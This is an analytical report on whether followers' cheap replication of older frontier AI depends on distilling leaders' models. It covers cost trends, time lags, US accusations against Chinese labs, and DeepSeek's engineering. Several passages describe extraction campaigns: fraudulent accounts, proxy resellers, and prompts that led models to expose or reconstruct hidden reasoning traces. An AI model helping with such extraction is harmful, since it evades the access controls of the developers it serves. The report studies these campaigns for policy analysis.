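# Does cheap replication of past frontier AI depend on frontier models as teachers?

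## The falling cost of matching older frontier models, and three ways leaders may contribute

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a huge body of text. They measure the work of training, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the capability index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, according to its *Our latest work*. The trailing edge is capability that the frontier reached some time ago and that other developers now reproduce.

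Being first to reach a new level of AI capability is very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Reaching the same level a year or two later costs a small fraction of what the leader paid, and people who follow the industry disagree about why. Followers may be learning from the leaders' models, in which case their low costs depend on the leaders' spending and could rise if the leaders cut off access. Or the savings may come from cheaper chips and from research that followers would have done anyway.

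"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to the developer's one-time cost of training a model to some older level of capability, or to the price customers pay per token to use it. The two often fall together because a smaller model takes less compute both to train and to run. But many developers spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, by training a small model for longer than is efficient. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the ratio that makes the best use of a training budget.

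### Training a model to an old level

The trailing-edge cost curve shows how the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls over time. Meanwhile, the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and their compute fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November).

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 survey of published estimates, gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year. It puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold, and its author says the guess might change from day to day. The usual method is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Few developers publish their compute and most tests become too easy within a few years, so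 each line is fitted to only a few points. The error bars on the estimates in the survey range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three of the lower ones: Epoch AI's estimate that the compute required halves every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that used the least compute yet for their level, and a weighted average of its fitted lines comes to roughly 60-fold a year, a halving every two months. In the discussion under it, a reader found 16- to 26-fold reasonable, if slightly high, for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, and thought threefold too low for catch-up.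 The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The low ones mostly cover pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and as noted in the same discussion, an analysis confined to pretraining misses both the later stages and any learning from other models.

Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold yearly fall in compute covers better data as well as better algorithms, so it already includes whatever followers gain from leaders' models, but it doesn't show how large that gain is. Epoch AI also estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold fall in compute over a year cuts the cost nearly fifteenfold.

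The scores below for individual models come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. It does this by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the results. The ECI therefore measures general strength on tests that can be marked, which is only a rough guide to usefulness at work.

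| Model and developer | First release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score, with interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 (122–134) |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind) | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 120 (116–122) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 (130–138) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 150 (146–158) |
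| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 (145–155) |

Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 show that Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 9B came close to GPT-4's level 15 months after GPT-4's release. It used about a fiftieth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell about twentyfold a year. (OpenAI's own June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122, which is closer still.) DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took 21 months and used about a sixth of the compute, which implies a fall of less than threefold a year. But its model is clearly better than GPT-4, so that rate is too low for matching GPT-4's level. The estimated rate can therefore vary widely with the choice of later model, even for one capability and one dataset. Google DeepMind also trains much larger models than Gemma, so Gemma's small training run may have relied on a much larger one.

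In the more recent pair, the gap was shorter: Moonshot AI, also Chinese, came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. It used about an eleventh of the compute, if the guess about GPT-5's compute is right.

All these figures cover a model's own training but leave out the experiments that came before, and experiments take up most of the compute that AI companies use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese followers, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A follower that already knows which method works can presumably avoid some failed experiments, and these figures would not show that saving.

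### Using one

Prices are easier to observe, because companies publish them. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million for the same score. OpenAI charges more per token for the newer model, so the cost fell roughly threefold over eight months, equivalent to a little more than fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the source of this comparison, gives a very rough general rate of five- to tenfold a year.

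The price is falling because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and to reach answers in fewer tokens, and because chips and the software that runs the models are improving. Epoch AI expects some limit to this, since models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, however they are trained. It also warns that models trained by imitation do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Some of the measured fall in price may therefore be an artefact of the benchmarks.

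Prices also include a profit margin, which can shrink without any technical progress. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* (inference is the running of a finished model) reports that, among models with the same test scores, the prices of openly licensed models fall markedly more slowly than the lowest prices across all models. It suggests that cheap open models pushed the sellers of closed ones to charge less. If so, the open-model trend is the better guide to underlying cost.

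Leaders, as well as followers, sell older capability cheaply. To compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with an American model on cost, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small models, remained. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. A customer could buy roughly that level of capability from a follower or a leader at a broadly similar cost.

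### How far behind the followers are

The gap between leaders and followers can be measured in time as well as money. On the ECI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap looks shorter for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated this gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months when it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026.

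The four-month figure rests on a lenient rule, under which an open model has caught up as soon as the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag becomes six months. A rough check favours the longer figure, because the average gap was eight points and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about seven months. Epoch AI also says its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

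CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the effect of private tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about two months behind the frontier. On CAISI's own set, which included tests that no developer could have trained on, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI models the probability that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. It fits this formula to all the results at once to get a single ability score for each model, then estimates the lag by comparing scores with release dates.

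On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest open-weight model so far. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building web pages). Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but only ten cents less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

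Broader measures were less dramatic. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) computed a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier, or about six months behind on fitted trend lines. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that the gap was six months and was confident that it was at least four.

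The lag also varies widely by subject. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models score close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes government tests in which the model attacked a simulated company network and completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity in mid-2026, down from six to ten for earlier models. Epoch AI's October estimate is six to seven months.

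It is less clear whether followers are gaining on the leaders. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think they are, based on how long open models take to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step working before they answer. They took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which the researchers use as the starting point for models that carry out long tasks on a computer. These times don't measure the distance to the current frontier, which keeps moving while followers work on the previous advance. They also come from a small number of comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may outscore it on their tests.

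scaling01 makes a related distinction between looking backward and looking forward. The figures above are mostly backward-looking: they ask how long ago the leaders stood where the followers stand now. How long followers will need to reach today's frontier is a forecast, and it can be much longer. On scaling01's trend lines Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, only after 11 months. By late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months, with export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

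### How one company's spending can lower another's costs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or predictions of another, the teacher. In output distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, so anyone who can query the teacher can do it. In probability distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. This requires access to those probabilities, which the teacher's owner always has. Some specialists use "distillation" only for the second method, but most of the public argument is about the first. Synthetic data is a broader term for training text that a model wrote, rewrote or filtered. That model may be a stronger teacher, a weaker one, or the developer's own previous version.

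An early example shows why the compute needed for replication is awkward to count. Epoch AI recounts that DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Together, the two training runs used 103% of BERT's compute.

A leader's spending can benefit followers through its model's outputs. The leader sells access to the model, and a follower collects its answers and trains on them, ideally along with the reasoning traces (the step-by-step text before the final answer). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

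Leading developers can also offer frontier capabilities more cheaply through their own smaller models. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled versions of the full-size ones. In such cases, the company that paid to train the larger model has full access to it as a teacher and also sells the cheaper model.

Leaders may also contribute through knowledge that spreads to others. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that others get from a company's research without paying for it. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and gossip, and outsiders work backward from whatever is public. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Leaders benefit from spillovers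 too, since they read followers' papers.

Some of the decline in cost doesn't depend on contributions from the leaders. A follower can find its own improvements, as DeepSeek did with a more efficient version of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. Cheaper chips also lower costs for everyone who can buy them.

### Three claims of dependence

People who say that cheap models depend on frontier models may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that if nobody had paid for the frontier training runs, the cheap models would have arrived later or cost more. Spillovers of knowledge would be enough to make this true. A stronger claim is that without a stronger model's outputs to learn from, a follower with the right methods would have failed or paid far more. The strongest is that the teacher had to be the current leader, and that an older model or a free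 open-weight one would not have been enough.

The strongest claim implies the other two, but evidence for the modest one doesn't support the others. The AlphaFold 2 case suggests that an earlier success helps imitators, without showing whether they need its outputs. Likewise, proof that a follower trained on Claude's answers would show that the answers were available and useful, but not that the follower needed them or that another model's answers would have been worse.

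The claims also lead to different predictions. If followers need the current leader as a teacher, their lag should grow soon after leaders restrict access. If they need a teacher but can use an old one, restrictions would have a slow effect or almost none, because thousands of copies of strong open-weight models already exist and can't be recalled. If only knowledge matters, hiding outputs would change little, and secrecy about methods would matter more.

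There are four positions on these claims. The first is that cheap catch-up depends on answers that followers take from frontier models, so much of their apparent efficiency comes from the leaders' spending. The second, most directly opposed to the first, is that follower labs build most of their capability themselves, with their own data, engineering and trial-and-error training, and that other companies' outputs are a supplement. The third is that followers do depend on leaders, but for knowledge, because a developer who learns that a method works can rebuild it without any answers from the original model. The fourth is that student models do need a teacher, but that an older or openly available model will serve nearly as well as the current leader's.

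## The case that cheap catch-up rests on answers taken from frontier models

On this view, a follower's training run looks cheap because someone else has already paid for the hardest part, including the research and the failed experiments. Anthropic, OpenAI, three US security agencies and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, all apply some version of this view to Chinese companies.

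The question matters partly because of export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. If Chinese developers keep up despite having fewer chips, the controls look useless. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so doesn't show that innovation can make up for a chip shortage.

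### The accusations, from January 2025 to September 2026

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when very few reasoning models existed. OpenAI had previewed the best known, o1, only in September 2024. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reported that the two companies were banning accounts they suspected of distillation.

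OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users, which complicated the accusation. Nolan (2025) suggested in Fortune that the visible answers, which also went step by step, might have been enough to train a rival. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, recalls a different version in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in which DeepSeek tricked the model into revealing the hidden traces. Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI would struggle to prove what had happened without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

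OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs as it trained R1's successor. OpenAI said an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that this matters for costs because DeepSeek may have sped up its training with other companies' models, in which case its own hardware was only part of what R1 required.

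Anthropic followed with much more detail on 23 February, saying that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Google also reported a campaign that month of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces, but did not name who was responsible.

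The White House made the same accusation on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo to the heads of federal agencies in which Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, blamed actors based mostly in China for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

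Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If so, the campaign began a day before the White House memo and continued for six weeks after it. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

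On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest claim so far. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They add that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data.

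The advisory also lists the American models that particular companies used, and some of the dates are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after both DeepSeek models came out. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek released a revised R1 in mid-2025. But it was the original R1 that made DeepSeek famous for cheap replication, and the only listed models that clearly predate it are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. The list does not include o1, the model at the centre of the suspicions in 2025.

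The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, as Kratsios had already alleged, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Fable 5's answers could have improved K3 in the last weeks of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on a model of that size before Fable 5 came out. Older Claude models, which the agencies also list, could have contributed earlier.

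### What a developer can do with another model's answers

After pretraining, developers refine a model in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good solutions written by others. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways a stronger model's outputs can help with these stages or with pretraining.

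The most familiar way to use a stronger model as a teacher is to collect its worked answers to tasks such as repairing a program or analysing a table. A developer can also ask the stronger model for new tasks, which the model being trained then attempts by itself. Anthropic says some of the campaigns it detected were aimed at generating tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose.

Reasoning traces are more valuable for training a model than answers alone. Leading developers now hide them, but a follower can ask the frontier model for a substitute. Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude finished responses and asked it to write out the reasoning that could have led to them. That reasoning need not match how Claude arrived at the responses, as long as it is good enough for another model to learn from.

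In data cleaning, a strong model reads through a training set and removes duplicates, junk and subtle errors. The follower may end up with a better selection of its own data and no text written by the teacher. Lambert says most distillation is benign processing of this sort, which many models can do, although one tends to be best.

A strong model can also grade a weaker one's work. A sum is easy to check, but judging a more complex task can take a very capable model. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every interdependent feature. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade work against a rubric so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

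According to CNAS, these uses reinforce one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can solve a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. If it gets 16 attempts at each problem, it will solve only 1.6% of them at least once, and reinforcement learning will have almost no correct solutions to strengthen. If a teacher's worked solutions first raise its success rate to one in 20, it will solve 56% of the problems at least once. This is the best technical argument that followers depend on leaders, because it explains how a few billion tokens of teacher text, added at the right moment, could have a disproportionate effect on a training run that processes trillions.

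The same example shows the limit of a teacher's help. Once the student can solve some of the problems, it has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's text cannot replace those attempts. Lambert says that generating them takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, which is why Lambert had expected the argument over distillation to fade. Researchers have also seen many cases in which training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, so working out how to use teacher text is itself a research problem.

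A follower cannot copy a whole model through distillation either. Helen Toner, interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and an OpenAI board member from 2021 to 2023, distinguished distillation from stealing a model's parameters in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). A thief who gets the parameters has the finished model at once, while a company that distills still needs its own training pipeline and can only speed up or skip some of the steps.

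### How much text the accusers describe

All the counts of exchanges and accounts come from the accusers. Outsiders cannot see Anthropic's logs or the logs behind Google's figure of 100,000 prompts. The agencies also produced the "billions of tokens" figure themselves, and no independent body has published a count to compare it with.

The counts could be too low or too high. They leave out any campaign that nobody noticed, and when a company spreads its requests across several providers, each provider sees only some of them. The counts could be too high because some of the traffic may have been ordinary use. Anthropic says the reselling networks mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In its post, it explains how it recognises suspicious patterns but not how it separated the two when counting. The agencies say MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,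 for their everyday software work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of American developers, concedes in its brief that every method it lists for extracting reasoning traces also has benign uses.

In the Alibaba figures, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. That would be unremarkable for a programmer, which makes it hard to tell these accounts from ordinary users. According to Anthropic, a campaign is recognizable by its coordination, with hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same narrow skill.

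Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It sent the Alibaba letter before a Senate hearing on AI, and it wants tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Fortune (2026) treated the dispute as a problem for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, since investors might wonder whether a company can defend a lead that others can copy. If Anthropic were worried about that, it would have some reason to keep quiet.

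Exchanges are an awkward unit because they can range from a single line to a long program. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The range is a guess, and Anthropic did not say whether the companies had used its programming interface, its chat app or Claude Code. The table applies the same assumption to each company Anthropic has accused and compares the results with R1's entire supervised fine-tuning dataset, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, according to CNAS.

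| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 each | Size relative to R1's fine-tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 45–113 times |

CNAS uses Lambert's total to argue that the amount of text was enormous. It says that even if the first three companies had split that total, each share would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". Equal shares would be eight to 21 times as large as the dataset, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek, R1's developer, took less text from Claude than the dataset contains.

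Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, and were probably the work of a small team unknown to much of the company. The amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could matter more. Lambert's own team fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens and would have considered ten times as many very reasonable, so a few hundred billion could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. They would still be a small part of the text used to train a frontier model, which Toner puts at several trillion words.

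Distillation, or training on a leading model's answers, can produce massive gains in a skill for which a lab has no training pipeline of its own, and can help the lab catch up much sooner. But Lambert would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect on how far they trail the leaders.

### What the companies' persistence shows

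CNAS gives more weight to the accused companies' behaviour than to volume. These companies are skilled and well funded, and they compete in one of China's most competitive markets. They have queried American models for a long time, with some expense and ingenuity, and have adapted whenever American companies blocked them. CNAS argues that the practice would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them. The agencies similarly infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is at the core of Chinese development.

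The inference does support the claim that the teacher is useful. A small experiment like the one Lambert attributes to DeepSeek may come to nothing, but it is hard to believe that MiniMax made 13 million requests for no benefit. Buying access doesn't show that the teacher was necessary, however, because it doesn't show how much worse the alternatives were. A follower that needs worked solutions could pay human experts to write them, generate them with its own model, or query an older or openly available model. Anthropic would see the same traffic whether the best of these options cost 10% more than Claude or no other option existed, but losing access would hardly hurt the follower in the first case and would be a disaster in the second.

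Low prices weaken the inference further, because even a small benefit can justify a small expense. The agencies say the companies cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

Anthropic has some evidence on whether followers want the very latest model. When it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently believed that the newest teacher was the best. But switching between Claude models takes almost no effort, so even a slight improvement would have been reason enough to switch.

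Frontier developers also distill from their competitors. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes Elon Musk's testimony in the case against OpenAI. When a lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, Musk first said that AI companies generally distill one another. When pressed, he answered, "Partly." The US agencies list xAI's Grok among the frontier models that Chinese companies copied, so a company can evidently learn from a rival's outputs and still build a model that others want to copy.

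CNAS also cites remarks by Chinese researchers. Wang Xiang of Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies must give up their "reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes as a reference to distillation, and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. These remarks are good evidence that the practice is common, but weak evidence of how much it contributes. CNAS's further evidence includes limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved published models on specific benchmarks.

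The third addresses the alternatives to distillation. American developers can buy expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning from specialist suppliers such as Scale AI and Mechanize. China's equivalent industry is underdeveloped, and CNAS says only that Chinese labs "may" be using American models to fill the gap. If they are, distillation would be harder to replace than it looks, at least until Chinese suppliers grow. CNAS doesn't estimate what a Chinese lab would have to pay for the same data at home.

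CNAS acknowledges that nobody has measured the gain from distillation. Measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders don't have the model, its other training data or the distilled text, and the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test results can't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and are further behind on abstract puzzles. That could be because programming skills are easier to extract through distillation, or because Chinese companies chose to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

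Toner accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation and that it helps Chinese developers. But in April she told the Senate that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow so quickly, and that several other factors were at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers and other forms of theft. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. Toner spoke before Anthropic accused Alibaba and the agencies published their advisory. The alleged volume of distillation has nearly tripled since then, but neither accusation included a measurement of how much the distilled text helped the models trained on it.

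### China's denial and the Reuters review

On 9 September, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the US agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry spent most of its statement defending distillation as a neutral technique commonly used by companies around the world. It added that some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. It did not address the six companies individually or say that they had never trained on the outputs of American models.

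Chinese officials had taken a similar line in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the collection could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting on cases of theft, but made no firm commitment. Reuters revealed the exchange on 17 November in a report carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

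For the same report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These records are the best evidence that doesn't come from the accusers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. More recent documents describe software that automates the process and specialist workers who prepare the material.

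The review therefore confirms that Chinese developers train on American outputs, and that at least one of the accused companies has said so openly. But the examples concern narrow skills or small models, and the Shanghai dataset is tiny compared with the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter. Published papers can't reveal what Alibaba or Moonshot put into their best models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make the breakthroughs.

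A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a Chinese team can keep the American model's answer to a hard question and train on it as often as it likes. Lambert similarly describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power for anyone who can't get enough chips. If so, the leader's model saves followers computation that they could have done themselves with more chips.

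A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters named none of the three and reported no measurements to support either side. The official was speaking for a government about to restrict chip sales further, while the other two were closer to the work but may have wanted to defend it.

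## The case that follower labs mostly build capability themselves

Many researchers agree with the two people who told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made this argument to a House committee in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but said they "do not fully explain" how Chinese labs built world-class models, because distillation can improve a model only so far. Chan pointed to the labs' published innovations, which American researchers recognise, and said the labs had to economise because they were short of chips and money.

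Chan did not estimate how much each factor contributed. The labs' technical reports are better evidence because they show how the labs used their computing power. DeepSeek spent about 96% of V3's training compute on pretraining, using 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of that text. A follower has to pay for pretraining whether or not it later trains on another model's answers, and much of DeepSeek's work aimed to make this stage cheaper.

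### Engineering that lowers the cost

The largest saving comes from using only a small part of the model for each token. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces much of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most of V3's layers have one expert that processes every token and 256 others, of which the router picks eight per token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token.

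Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For V3 this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Training with all 671 billion parameters active would have taken 18 times as much compute. But a dense model of that size would be more capable, so the reduction in compute for equal capability is less than 18-fold.

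Llama 3.1 405B, a real dense model, makes a fairer comparison. Meta trained it on about as much text as V3, and the programmer Simon Willison notes that the training took 30.84 million GPU hours (one AI chip running for an hour). That is 11 times V3's total, although the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought V3 looked like the stronger model. Llama also has 11 times as many active parameters, so sparsity alone could account for the difference in hours.

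Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affected only whether the router picked it. After each training step, the software lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

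DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention needs. To relate a new token to earlier ones, a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, in a cache that grows with the length of the text. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs the keys and values from it. By V3's published dimensions, the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer, about 98% fewer than the 32,768 that uncompressed attention of the same shape would hold. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at about 93%, but still calls it a major reason for DeepSeek's low prices. Compression mainly helps when a model is writing, which models do a great deal of during reinforcement learning, so it can make that stage of training cheaper too.

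The company went further with its next major model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. It uses two kinds of attention. One merges the cached entries of neighbouring tokens and uses only the most relevant merged entries. The other merges far more tokens into each entry but uses all the merged entries. When the text is a million tokens long, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model.

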